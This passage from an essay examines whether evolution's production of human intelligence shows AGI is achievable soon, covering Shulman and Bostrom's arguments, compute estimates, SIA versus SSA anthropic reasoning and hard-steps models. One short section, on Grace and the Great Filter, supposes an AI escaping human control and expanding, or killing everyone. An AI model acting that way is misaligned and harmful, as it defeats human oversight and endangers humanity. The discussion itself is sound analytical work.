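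Moravec also used the comparison with flight to explain why AI had progressed slowly. Flying is extremely difficult with too little power for the weight, and he estimated that the computers of the 1970s were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at tasks such as seeing. He thought engineers could close this gap in ten years. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he reported that computers were gaining capacity about ten million times faster than nervous systems had during our evolution, but that the machines AI researchers used had spent decades at the level of an insect's brain. His forecast was wrong about the date, but this doesn't show that he misjudged the difficulty.

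The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out more formally and with a longer deadline. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reasons as follows, using "AI" to mean AI of at least human level:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, unless something such as a disaster or a ban prevents it, there will be AI before long.

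"Before long" means within centuries. The argument for the second premise is that evolution works without intelligence or planning, so people, who have both, should be able to get the same result much faster.

Chalmers anticipated the objection that evolution had needed "an enormous amount of luck" to produce intelligence. He answered by adding to his first premise that evolution did so "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who believes in extraordinary luck then has to deny that premise, which he still found plausible. In most contexts this would be a reasonable reply, since a theory that needs extraordinary luck to explain what we see is usually a bad theory. But if enough planets exist, some will be extraordinarily lucky, and if intelligence is hard to evolve, everyone who thinks about the question will live on one of those.

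### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments that people might have in mind when they appeal to evolution. They call the first the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
2. If evolution managed this, doing so must be "non-hard" for a process of that kind.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, engineers should not find it extremely difficult to build a machine with human-level intelligence.
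4. If they do not find it extremely difficult, they will probably succeed fairly soon.
5. So engineers will build such a machine before long.

This version of the argument leaves open how engineers would create intelligence. It takes evolution's success as a sign that intelligent algorithms are not too rare or too well hidden among all possible algorithms, so some kind of search should find one that runs on practical hardware.

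Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise and are willing to grant the fourth. The third depends on optimism about human ingenuity, which has to be supported by something other than evolution. They point out that too much optimism also makes the argument useless, because if AI researchers could solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution, we can expect them to build AGI whether or not intelligence was hard to evolve.

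In his slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman gives some support for the third premise. Natural selection works through small random changes to what already exists, with huge populations and a great deal of time. People have less time and fewer resources, but they can use theory and plan ahead. They have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which are all relatively hard for evolution to create. So he treats the difficulty of evolving something as an upper limit on how difficult it should be for people.

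An upper limit on how hard AGI is to build can't show that it is hard. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, engineers might find AGI easy, just as fission was easier for them than for evolution. So if the second premise is false, that removes one reason to believe in Easy AGI but gives little reason to believe in Hard AGI.

Shulman and Bostrom call the second version the argument from evolutionary algorithms. It keeps the first two premises but replaces the next two with the claim that we will soon have computers fast enough for a genetic algorithm to do, within a human timescale, as much optimising as natural selection did throughout our evolutionary past. A genetic algorithm generates many candidate solutions to a problem, keeps the best, varies them and repeats. If the claim is true, we could produce human-level intelligence by rerunning something like evolution,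 even if nobody understood how the result worked.

### A success on every inhabited planet

Both versions need the second premise, that human intelligence was not too hard to evolve. To test it, Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses:

- **Non-hard Intelligence:** A smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, because there are many simple algorithms for intelligence that evolution can easily find. Human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life.
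- **Hard Intelligence:** Workable algorithms are rare, and no smooth path leads to them. Evolution finds one only by extraordinary luck, on 1 in 10^1000 planets with life.

The two hypotheses differ greatly about what happens on a typical planet, and there are far fewer civilisations under Hard Intelligence. But under both hypotheses, every civilisation finds that evolution produced its ancestors, just as the aliens in Bostrom's example would all answer yes.

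Shulman's slides illustrate this with sonar, the ability of animals such as bats to find their way by echoes. Because sonar evolved on Earth, we can reasonably infer that it is not absurdly hard to evolve. If it were, we would expect to live on a planet without it, and we could notice that it was missing. We can't make the same inference about intelligence, because a planet without intelligent life has no one to notice that intelligence is missing. An engineer who knew only that both had evolved on Earth therefore couldn't conclude that they were about equally difficult.

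This undermines part of Moravec's reasoning. He held that if something is too difficult for our technology to build, we shouldn't expect to find it in the biological world. That may be true of traits such as wings and eyes, but people should expect to find human-level intelligence on their own planet however difficult it was to produce, because they have it themselves.

### The cost of running evolution again

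Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing power it would take to repeat the evolution of intelligence. The estimate assumes that intelligence was not hard to evolve, so that evolution on one planet is enough to produce it.

Much of evolution's work would not need to be repeated to produce AI. Computers run on electricity, for example, so nobody would need to evolve the chemistry that powers living cells. Shulman and Bostrom therefore start with nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago. They count neurons instead of animals because testing the candidates usually takes more computation than any other part of a genetic algorithm, and testing a brain probably requires simulating it as it develops and learns.

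Their calculation has four steps:

1. There are about 10^19 insects in the world. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. This is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand.
2. Multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10 million of them, with under 10^18 neurons between them.
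3. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second to run. A more realistic one takes 1.2 million, and the most detailed might take 10,000 times as many again. Models that treat groups of neurons together could cost 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one.
4. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life did.

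Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The upper figure follows from their inputs: 10^25 neurons, times a speed-up of 10^9, times 10^10 operations per second per neuron, is 10^44. The lower figure seems to be a slip, because even one operation per second per neuron, the least demanding case they describe, gives 10^34.

Both figures were far beyond the computers of the time. The fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, performed about 10^16 operations per second. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century of growth at that rate would multiply computing power by about 10^15, barely enough to bring a machine like the K computer to the bottom of the published range.

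Since then, the largest machines have grown at roughly the expected pace. TOP500 (2026), which ranks supercomputers, put a new Chinese machine, LineShine, first in June 2026. It runs at 2.198 × 10^18 operations per second, about 200 times as fast as the K computer. It kept first place in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

Data centres for AI are much larger, though they aren't built for this kind of ranking. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, which found that the two biggest sites together have the computing power of about 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that the biggest known sites have the equivalent of 15.8 million in total. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second at the low numerical precision that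 is enough for AI systems. The supercomputer rankings use a much higher precision, so the rows of the table are only loosely comparable.

| Machine | Operations per second | Factor short of 10^31 | Factor short of 10^44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, when Shulman and Bostrom wrote | 10^16 | 10^15 | 10^28 |
| LineShine, 2026 | 2.2 × 10^18 | 5 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Two largest AI sites, 2026 | 2 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^9 | 5 × 10^22 |
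| Biggest known AI sites combined, 2026 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^8 | 6 × 10^21 |

If the lower end of the range should be 10^34, every figure in the third column is 1,000 times too small.

Clever engineering could reduce the requirement, because evolution was not directed at intelligence and produced it wastefully. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often worked against them. Animals that usually die young have little time to benefit from learning. Much of the selection acted on other traits, such as those involved in the endless contest between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck with a design that no small change would improve. A programmer could avoid most of this waste and give candidates a series of gradually harder intelligence tests.

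Shulman and Bostrom think such measures could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). But they found no basis for estimating how many, and wrote that it could be 5, 10 or 25. The difference matters more now than it did in 2012. With the two largest AI sites, a reduction of 5 orders of magnitude would not be enough for any figure in the range, 10 would just meet the published lower figure, and 25 would be enough even for the highest.

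The estimate covers only the candidates' brains, and it is also unclear what kind of world they would need to live in. If they could evolve by playing simple games or proving theorems, simulating the environment would take little computation, and a short test might replace the simulation of a whole life. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the environment would have to be as realistic as the world our ancestors lived in. An artificial one designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. A sceptic could still insist that general intelligence develops only in a world as rich as our ancestors'. That world already existed for evolution to act in, but simulating it down to its smallest particles would be hopeless, and giving the candidates robot bodies in the real world could take millions of years.

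Shulman and Bostrom doubt that anyone could reduce the computing power required enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed. That leaves the argument from problem difficulty, which relies on an intuition about what engineers can do and includes no figures for computing power. Both arguments assume that evolution on one planet is enough to produce intelligence. If Hard Intelligence were true, reliably producing intelligence by simulating evolution could mean simulating something like 10^1000 planets.

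### SIA makes easy evolution almost certain

Whether our existence is evidence against Hard Intelligence depends on whether we accept SIA or SSA. SIA favours hypotheses on which more people are in your situation. If most planets with life produce intelligence, there are about 10^1000 times as many civilisations as there would be under Hard Intelligence. So on SIA, someone who starts out equally confident in the two hypotheses should end up favouring Non-hard Intelligence by 10^1000 to 1.

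No realistic discovery in biology could overturn odds like these. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA would still favour Non-hard Intelligence by 10^976 to 1. Such a person should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Non-hard Intelligence is true. In his slides, Shulman calls this "almost an a priori argument", meaning that it hardly depends on observation.

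Our observations still matter, because SIA counts only people whose situation is indistinguishable from ours. For instance, we know that humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence were extremely easy to evolve, it would usually arise early in a planet's life, so there would be more civilisations in total but fewer that arose as late as ours.

A simple model shows how this works. Suppose that intelligence is equally likely to arise at any time, with an average waiting time of T billion years. The number of planets where it arises at an age of about 4.5 billion years is then proportional to

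(1/T) × e^(−4.5/T)

The number of civilisations that arose when ours did is largest when T is 4.5. It would be about 800 times smaller if T were ten times shorter, and about 370 times smaller if T were 1,000 times longer. So SIA favours an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence typically takes several billion years and arises fairly often, though not on every planet with life. SIA still disfavours Hard Intelligence by an enormous factor, because the number of civilisations keeps falling as T grows.

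### The empty sky and the Great Filter

We also see no sign of intelligent aliens. If civilisations were common and tended to spread through space, one of them might have colonised the Earth before humans evolved, or at least made itself visible. Some combination of barriers must prevent most lifeless planets from producing a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy. The economist Robin Hanson called this combination the Great Filter.

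Some of the barriers might lie in our past, if life rarely begins or rarely becomes intelligent. Others might lie in our future, if travel between stars is practically impossible or civilisations nearly always destroy themselves first. An empty sky is compatible with either, but SIA makes future barriers much more likely, because they allow more civilisations to reach our present stage.

Suppose that a billion planets are close enough for us to have noticed if a civilisation had spread from any of them. If every civilisation at our stage goes on to spread, then at most about one of these planets can have produced a civilisation that reached our stage. If no civilisation ever spreads, all billion might have done so. SIA can therefore multiply the odds that no civilisation spreads by as much as a billion. Someone who began with 0.1% confidence in that possibility would end up favouring it by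 about a million to one. This helps the evolutionary argument, since the empty sky is then no reason to think that intelligence is hard to evolve.

Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, applied the same reasoning to the Great Filter and found that three anthropic principles, including SSA and SIA, imply a greater risk of human extinction than people otherwise assume, though SSA gives different results with some parameters. *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* summarises the argument from SIA. SIA favours worlds with large populations at our stage, so the barriers in the past are small and the barriers still to come must be large.

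Grace argued in *SIA says AI is no big threat* that AI is a poor candidate for such a barrier. An AI that escaped human control and reshaped much of the reachable universe would have passed through the whole Great Filter. It would be as visible from far away as a civilisation that had spread there, and might well have reached us already. So if our planet is about to produce such an AI, we must be the first in our part of the universe to get this far, and there is only one civilisation in our position, whereas there could be many if we are not about to produce one. SIA therefore counts against an expanding AI, by a factor as large as the combined strength of the extra barriers that must then lie behind us.

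Under SSA, the answer depends on the reference class. If the class includes AIs, we should strongly expect no expanding AI, because one would create so many later observers that it would be surprising to find ourselves among the earliest. If the class contains only humans, Grace thinks we should strongly expect such an AI, because an AI that ended human history soon would keep the number of humans small and make our early place among them less surprising. She traces both results to the doomsday argument.

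Grace's point is about AIs that spread, but an AGI could be catastrophic without spreading. An AGI that killed everyone and then broke down, or never left the Earth, would leave the sky as empty as it is now. It could be part of the Great Filter like any other cause of extinction, so SIA gives no comparable reason to rule it out. The point also doesn't show that AGI is hard to build, because people might easily build one that stays under control and never expands.

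For someone who rejects SIA, the empty sky does little to show that the barriers lie ahead of us. Xu and Shulman (2021), in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, cite work by Sandberg and others suggesting that scientists' uncertainty about how often life begins spans more than 200 orders of magnitude. With uncertainty that wide, it was quite likely all along that we would turn out to be alone. Only SIA's heavy weighting towards many civilisations rules out the large early barriers that would otherwise explain the silence.

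### Simulated observers

All of this assumes that we live in an old and mostly empty galaxy, which SIA also gives us reason to doubt. Bostrom's simulation argument starts from the idea that computer simulations of brains might be conscious. If so, an advanced civilisation could create vast numbers of simulated people with experiences just like ours, and they might far outnumber the people outside simulations.

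Someone who doesn't accept SIA can accept this reasoning and still doubt that we are simulated, because its assumptions might be false. Perhaps simulated brains aren't conscious, or nobody ever runs such simulations. SIA turns even a small initial chance that the assumptions are true into near certainty, because the worlds where they hold contain so many more people in our apparent situation.

The number of simulated people depends on how much computing advanced civilisations do, which depends on how much of the universe's matter and energy they have taken over. Once intelligence arises often enough for civilisations to claim most of these resources, making it more common would divide the same resources among more civilisations and add hardly any simulated people. So SIA no longer favours the hypothesis that intelligence is as easy to evolve as the observations allow. Shulman and Bostrom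 conclude that intelligence could arise some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system, but not so rarely that most of the resources go unclaimed.

Hard Intelligence is practically ruled out even so, and the evolutionary argument still holds. But Shulman and Bostrom think the simulation argument arguably makes Grace's conclusion irrelevant, because SIA now favours worlds where at least some civilisations do spread, and the apparently empty sky may be part of a simulation. Advanced AI would also make it easier to create huge simulated populations, which gives a follower of SIA a separate reason to think that AI is feasible.

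Xu and Shulman develop the same reply to the claim that SIA predicts our doom. Simulations are most numerous when civilisations commonly colonise space, so SIA gives no reason to think that unsimulated civilisations like ours usually meet a barrier later. Xu and Shulman do not endorse SIA, and prefer approaches like Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which they think better avoids certain self-destructive confusions.

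### Infinite populations

Many people will distrust SIA because it settles a question about evolution with almost no evidence about evolution. Shulman and Bostrom share some of this unease, and they connect it with the objection that SIA requires anyone who gives an infinite population any chance at all to be certain that the population is infinite. Both problems arise because SIA favors larger populations without limit. They add that the hypothesis that future technology will allow arbitrarily large amounts of computing can dominate every calculation, even if you give it only a small probability.

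The certainty that the world is infinite also creates a problem for the argument about evolution. In an infinite universe with enough variety, intelligence arises infinitely often even if it needs extraordinary luck each time. There are then infinitely many people like us under both Hard Intelligence and Non-hard Intelligence, so simply counting them no longer favours either hypothesis. A follower of SIA needs a further rule for comparing infinite populations, which SIA does not include, and the result depends on the rule chosen. Counting people per unit of volume, for example, would restore the factor of 10^1000.

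Defenders can accept these consequences and be certain that infinitely many people like them exist, and be willing to bet on easy evolution against almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom remark that anyone prepared to accept such consequences in other cases may as well accept them here, and will find the evolutionary argument well supported. A defender might instead attribute the problem to the infinity, and hold that nobody should assign ordinary probabilities to infinite populations.

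There are also reasons to accept SIA despite its oddities. Shulman's slides describe a radio show that tosses a coin and calls one random number from the phone directory if it lands heads, or 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails 100 times as likely as heads. SIA treats your existence as evidence in the same way. The slides also mention collective betting. If everyone in God's Coin Toss bets a dollar on tails at even odds, a thousand people win if the coin lands tails and only ten lose if it lands heads, so the group does well by betting as SIA recommends before its members learn their room numbers.

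Neither case settles the matter. The people in the telephone directory exist whether or not the show calls them, and they can notice that their phone hasn't rung, but it is much less clear that there is a directory of possible people, some of whom get to exist. Someone could also agree that everyone should bet on tails, because so many people gain if they do, without agreeing that tails is more probable.

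### SSA leaves the question open

Under SSA, you judge a hypothesis by the share of the reference class that would observe what you observe, with no built-in preference for large populations. If the class consists of all evolved intelligent beings, every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, under either hypothesis, so our existence doesn't change the confidence we should have in Hard Intelligence.

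SSA implies the same conclusion about AGI with many branches if we count only people alive now, but the conclusion is easier to defend here. Counting only people alive now leaves out those killed by a catastrophic AGI, although they were observers too. A planet where intelligence never evolved has no such people to leave out, because nobody ever lived there.

SSA's implications still depend on the reference class. If the class included every animal that has experiences, then under Hard Intelligence nearly all its members would live on planets without human-level minds, and finding yourself with one would be astonishing. SSA would then count against Hard Intelligence almost as heavily as SIA does. Shulman and Bostrom avoid this by considering classes such as "humans" or "evolved intelligent beings". That seems reasonable, since only beings of this kind can ask the question, though SSA doesn't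 require this choice.

For SSA to be neutral between the two hypotheses, the universe must also be large enough that evolved observers would probably exist somewhere under both. Bostrom attached this condition to his original example about life on other planets. If the odds are 1 in 10^1000, the universe would have to be far larger than the part we can observe, which contains perhaps 10^24 stars. If those were the only stars, and every one had a planet with life, the chance that intelligence would arise on any of them under Hard Intelligence would be about 1 in 10^976. Our existence would then be overwhelming evidence against Hard Intelligence, whichever rule we used.

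So whether our existence is evidence about Hard Intelligence depends on cosmology. It is not evidence if the universe is infinite or unimaginably large. It would also not be evidence if many worlds is true and quantum events decide which mutations occur, because evolution could then have the extra chances it needs to produce intelligence in other Everett branches. For a less extreme version of the hypothesis, a much smaller universe would be enough. If most stars had a planet with life, and intelligence arose on one in a trillion of those planets, the observable universe alone would contain plenty of civilisations. Under SSA, our existence alone would then not favour either this version or Non-hard Intelligence over the other.

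SSA supports firm conclusions about traits that observers did not need in order to exist. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of two hypotheses, initially equally likely, on which echolocation is found on either 1% or 100% of planets with populations of observers like ours. Finding it on Earth favours the second by 100 to 1. SSA cannot be used in this way to assess traits that our existence required. The origin of life, complex cells and nervous systems could each have been extremely unlikely, as could the layout of the solar system or even the laws of physics, and every observer would still find them. Anyone using SSA therefore has to rely on other facts about evolution, such as whether animals outside our line of descent became intelligent and when the main transitions took place.

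Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects do not severely weaken the evolutionary argument, because SIA supports its second premise strongly and SSA, once these other facts are included, supports it perhaps moderately. Chalmers is a little more cautious in his response to them in *The Singularity: A Reply*. He agrees that extraordinary luck, which we can normally dismiss as improbable, is harder to dismiss here. He is fairly sympathetic to SIA and still thinks the evolutionary argument is worth taking seriously, but he gives it a secondary role because of these doubts and others about how complex an evolutionary history would have to be.

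He now argues mainly that people will eventually be able to simulate a human brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. This argument has its own difficulties, but the selection effect does not weaken it. Even if brains like ours evolve on only one planet in 10^1000, we live on such a planet, and engineers could copy our brains without repeating the luck that produced them.

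## Evidence from evolution that selection does not hide

Under SSA, our estimate of how hard intelligence is to evolve should depend on the parts of the evolutionary record that could have been different without preventing us from existing.

### Traits that observers did not need

Intelligent beings could live on a planet without echolocation and notice that it was missing, so its presence on Earth is evidence about how easily it evolves. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of two hypotheses, one in which echolocation exists on 1% of planets with observers and one in which it exists on all of them.

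If you start out 50% confident in each hypothesis, finding out about bats raises your confidence in the second to 99%:

Pr(common | bats) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99

For a trait that observers need, such as a nervous system, both likelihoods would be 1 and your confidence would stay at 50%.

Observation selection guarantees only one origin of a trait that observers need, in the line that leads to them. If a mental ability also evolved independently in animals outside that line, which biologists call convergent evolution, the extra origin is evidence that the ability is not very hard to evolve.

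### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles have. Shulman and Bostrom list other animals that became clever after their ancestors split from ours.

| Animal | When its last common ancestor with humans lived | Abilities |
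|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual communication, tool use |
| Corvids (crows and ravens) | About 300 million years ago | Making tools, deceiving rivals to protect stored food |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, a sense of number, recognising themselves in a mirror |

A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, although nobody had trained her to do it.

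These animals are evidence because your confidence that intelligence is hard to evolve is the sum of your confidence in each way it could be hard. Suppose you start out 30% confident that it is extremely hard, with 10% on an obstacle before the first nervous systems, 10% on one between those and crow-level minds, and 10% on one between crows and humans. If the evidence from octopuses and crows eliminates the middle possibility and doesn't affect the others, the other two obstacles account for 20 of the remaining 90 percentage points, and your confidence falls to 22%.

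How much we should lower the probability of the middle possibility depends on whether evolution could have developed the minds of clever animals further. Chess programs beat humans at chess, but nobody can easily adapt them to other tasks. Shulman and Bostrom warn that the brains of octopuses or crows might be limited in a similar way, despite their apparent generality. If so, the repeated evolution of such brains is only weak evidence of how hard AGI is.

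Luck could also have come earlier and benefited all these animals at once. They share the laws of physics, the solar system, the Earth's geology, and also nervous systems, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once. Some obscure feature of their wormlike common ancestor might also have been essential to every clever animal since, and might have taken extraordinary luck to produce. Similarly, eyes have developed in many groups of animals, but they all use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes that this ancestor already had.

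Later events could also have been lucky for several lineages at once. Suppose large dinosaurs kept cleverer land animals from evolving until an asteroid wiped the dinosaurs out. Elephants and crows might then owe their intelligence to the same accident as humans. Octopuses would then be better evidence, since it is less obvious why the asteroid would have helped them.

Shared luck doesn't always matter for AI. For example, an engineer doesn't need to reproduce the Earth's geology. Shulman and Bostrom are more concerned about neurons, because computer models that predict the behaviour of single neurons well might still omit something important.

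None of these animals reached human-level intelligence, so convergence cannot show that the last stretch was easy. Their failure to reach it does not show that the stretch was hard either, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following, even if crows and elephants were close. Humans have driven many species extinct and fill the niche of dominant tool-user. If this is typical, most observers will find no equals on their planet even where human-level intelligence is easy to evolve.

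### Did bird and mammal brains evolve separately?

Crows count as a second example only to the extent that they did not inherit their abilities from an ancestor we share. In mammals, much of reasoning and communication happens in the neocortex, an outer sheet of neurons arranged in six layers. Birds have nothing that looks like it. Yet according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, corvids and parrots have brains of 1 to 25 grams but cognitive abilities on a par with those of chimpanzees, whose brains weigh about 400 grams.

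Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes a decades-long dispute about this. In the 1960s, the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found that a region deep in the bird brain contains circuits resembling those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from their common ancestor, a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. Luis Puelles later compared embryos, found that the two regions grow from different parts of the developing brain, and concluded that they had evolved independently.

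Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two approaches. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña et al., 2025) tracked the formation of neurons in chicks, geckos and mice, and found that equivalent circuits develop at different times and in different brain regions in these animals. Marco Grillo, who worked on the study, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which do the same job but develop in very different ways (Stockholm University, *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms*, 2025).

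The other two studies found more shared inheritance. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, from a team at Heidelberg University, compared cell types. Inhibitory neurons quieten other neurons, and birds share most types of them with mammals and reptiles. Most types of excitatory neuron have diverged, except in regions related to the hippocampus. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses, and found strong similarities between birds and mammals, especially in the inhibitory neurons.

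Of the experts Quanta Magazine interviewed, one thought Puelles was right, another thought the results were closer to Karten's ideas, and a third said both men were right. A later paper on reptile brains, *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, still describes the correspondence between brain regions in different vertebrates as a matter of long-standing debate.

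The question about AGI doesn't require settling this disagreement. The studies make it more likely that evolution got from a simple vertebrate brain to complex circuits at least twice, which is evidence against a very hard step in the past 320 million years, up to the level of a crow. But birds and mammals may both have built their brains from inherited inhibitory neurons and control sequences, much as separately evolved eyes use inherited opsins. If those components took extraordinary luck to evolve, the luck came before birds and mammals separated, so studying birds cannot reveal it. Octopuses further narrow down when such luck could have been needed, because their brains have almost nothing in common with ours except neurons.

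*Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four features that birds and mammals developed independently and that complex thought may require. They include large numbers of neurons that combine information, and a region that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex. If both groups developed these features, a crow's intelligence is somewhat less likely to depend on mechanisms that could never have led to ours.

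### Carter's coincidence

Evolutionary steps that happened only once leave no second example to examine, but their dates can still be informative. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out a coincidence between the time intelligent life took to evolve on the Earth and the time for which the Earth stays habitable. Intelligent life appeared when the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, and the slowly brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. The two times differ by only about a quarter, although there is no obvious reason why they should be close.

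Carter compared three possibilities for how long intelligence would typically take to evolve if a planet stayed habitable indefinitely:

- If it typically takes much less time than the habitable period, most observers should find themselves on a young planet.
- If it takes about as long as the habitable period, our date is unsurprising, but we need a coincidence to explain why two unrelated processes take the same time.
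- If it takes much longer, it never happens on most planets. On the few where it does, it has to happen before the planet becomes uninhabitable, and our date is again unsurprising.

Carter chose the last of these and concluded that intelligent life is very rare.

The conclusion depends on the range of times you consider possible at the start. Suppose you think the typical time for intelligence to evolve could be anything from a million to 10^16 years, with equal probability for each factor of ten. Our late arrival is strong evidence against everything below a billion years. That leaves one factor of ten near the habitable period and six above it, so you should be about 86% confident that intelligence is rare. If your range had stopped at 10^11 years, you would be only 50% confident. Shulman and Bostrom accept that the starting range should be very broad, since biologists cannot estimate the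 typical time directly.

So timing gives followers of SSA a reason to doubt that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman points out that if intelligence had arisen in the first 1% of the Earth's habitable period, we could infer that it was very easy to evolve. But the actual timing also limits how many unlikely events could have led to us.

### Hanson's locks

Robin Hanson explains this limit with a story about locks, which Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has to open five locks, one after another, by trying combinations at random. The locks have one to five dials with ten numbers each, so on average they take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. With unlimited time, you could tell which lock was which from how long each took to open.

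Now suppose that each person has only one hour for all five locks, and you hear only about those who succeed. About one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. In Hanson's example of a successful attempt, the locks take 0.00491, 0.0865, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. You can still recognise the two easiest locks, but the other three take similar times even though one of them is a hundred times as hard as another.

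They look alike because anyone who had spent ten hours on the hardest lock would have run out of time. A run succeeds only in the rare case that every hard lock opens quickly, and the one-hour limit determines how quickly. Even a lock that took a million years on average would open within about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a typical successful run.

In Carter's model, evolution corresponds to the person with the locks, and the habitable period corresponds to the hour. A hard step is a transition whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable, even once everything it requires is in place. We can only see a run that succeeded, so the time a hard step took on Earth does not indicate how hard it was.

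However, the timing of evolution does give evidence of how many hard steps there were. The habitable time left after the last hard step has roughly the same distribution as the time each hard step takes. If there were a hundred hard steps, they would fill nearly the whole habitable period, and observers would usually appear just before their planet became uninhabitable.

### Counting the hard steps

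A short calculation gives the limit. Suppose that n hard steps have to happen in order, and that each has a constant chance per year of happening once its turn comes. Call their expected waiting times τ₁, τ₂ and so on. When these are all much longer than t, the chance of completing every step by time t is approximately

t^n / (n! × τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ)

Let t₀ be the whole habitable period and tₑ the time at which intelligence appeared here. To find the share of successful planets that succeed as early as ours, divide the chance of finishing by tₑ by the chance of finishing by t₀. The waiting times cancel, which is why the hardness of the steps is invisible, and what remains is

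(tₑ / t₀)^n

With 4.5 billion years used and 1.1 billion left, tₑ/t₀ is 4.5/5.6, or about 0.80. For seven hard steps, the result is between 21% and 22%, close to the 21% that Shulman and Bostrom report from Hanson's work. The table gives the results for other numbers of steps.

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as the Earth | Average time left over |
|---|---|---|
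| 1 | 80% | 2.8 billion years |
| 4 | 42% | 1.1 billion years |
| 7 | 22% | 700 million years |
| 20 | 1.3% | 270 million years |
| 100 | 1 in 3 billion | 55 million years |

Four hard steps fit best, but seven are far from ruled out, since a result with a 22% chance is not surprising. Shulman and Bostrom's limit of fewer than eight hard steps is therefore rough. The model gives much stronger evidence against hundreds of steps. Selection cannot have sped up all of evolution by supplying a lucky accident every few million years, so ordinary evolution must have been enough for the long stretches between a few hard steps.

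The model also makes it unlikely that several hard steps fell within a short period. Suppose there were seven, and the last completed human intelligence. The other six could have happened at any time in the preceding 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them fell in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 0.8%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there was probably at most one hard step in that period. For the period since the first primates, 55 to 85 million years ago, the chance of a second hard step is still only about 7% to 11%.

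"At most one" hard step could still include the final breakthrough from ape to human, which would matter most. Selection would hide the difficulty of that step as it would any other's. Shulman adds that if the hard steps all came early, AI developers might have little warning, because a system with the abilities of a mouse or a chimpanzee could be close to human level.

The limit depends on how long the Earth would have stayed habitable. Shulman and Bostrom treat a billion more years as an upper bound, since something else might have made the planet unsuitable for large animals sooner. If only 300 million years were left, 28% of successful planets with 20 hard steps would finish as early as ours, and the limit would be much weaker. Disasters that wipe out the products of earlier steps would also make the model underestimate the number of steps, though Shulman and Bostrom think this effect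 is modest.

A different kind of luck would not show up in the timing of evolution. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but whichever design appears first takes over and prevents any other from developing. If only one design in a million can lead to human-level intelligence, almost no planet will ever produce it. Evolution proceeds at the usual pace on the few planets that start with such a design, so their inhabitants see nothing odd in the record. Shulman and Bostrom mention this possibility in a footnote, but it is a serious gap in the argument from timing, because AI designers might face the same kind of difficulty.

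### Were there any hard steps?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) argue in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that the Earth took billions of years to become suitable for humans. In their alternative model, this delay explains why humans appeared late, and there are no hard steps. Carter, by contrast, assumed that the Earth was ready for intelligent life all along.

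The most popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking them improbable. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations:

- **Lost evidence.** A step may have happened several times, with only one line of descendants surviving. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had acquired theirs. Biologists know of only three such species. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would recognise them as a second case.
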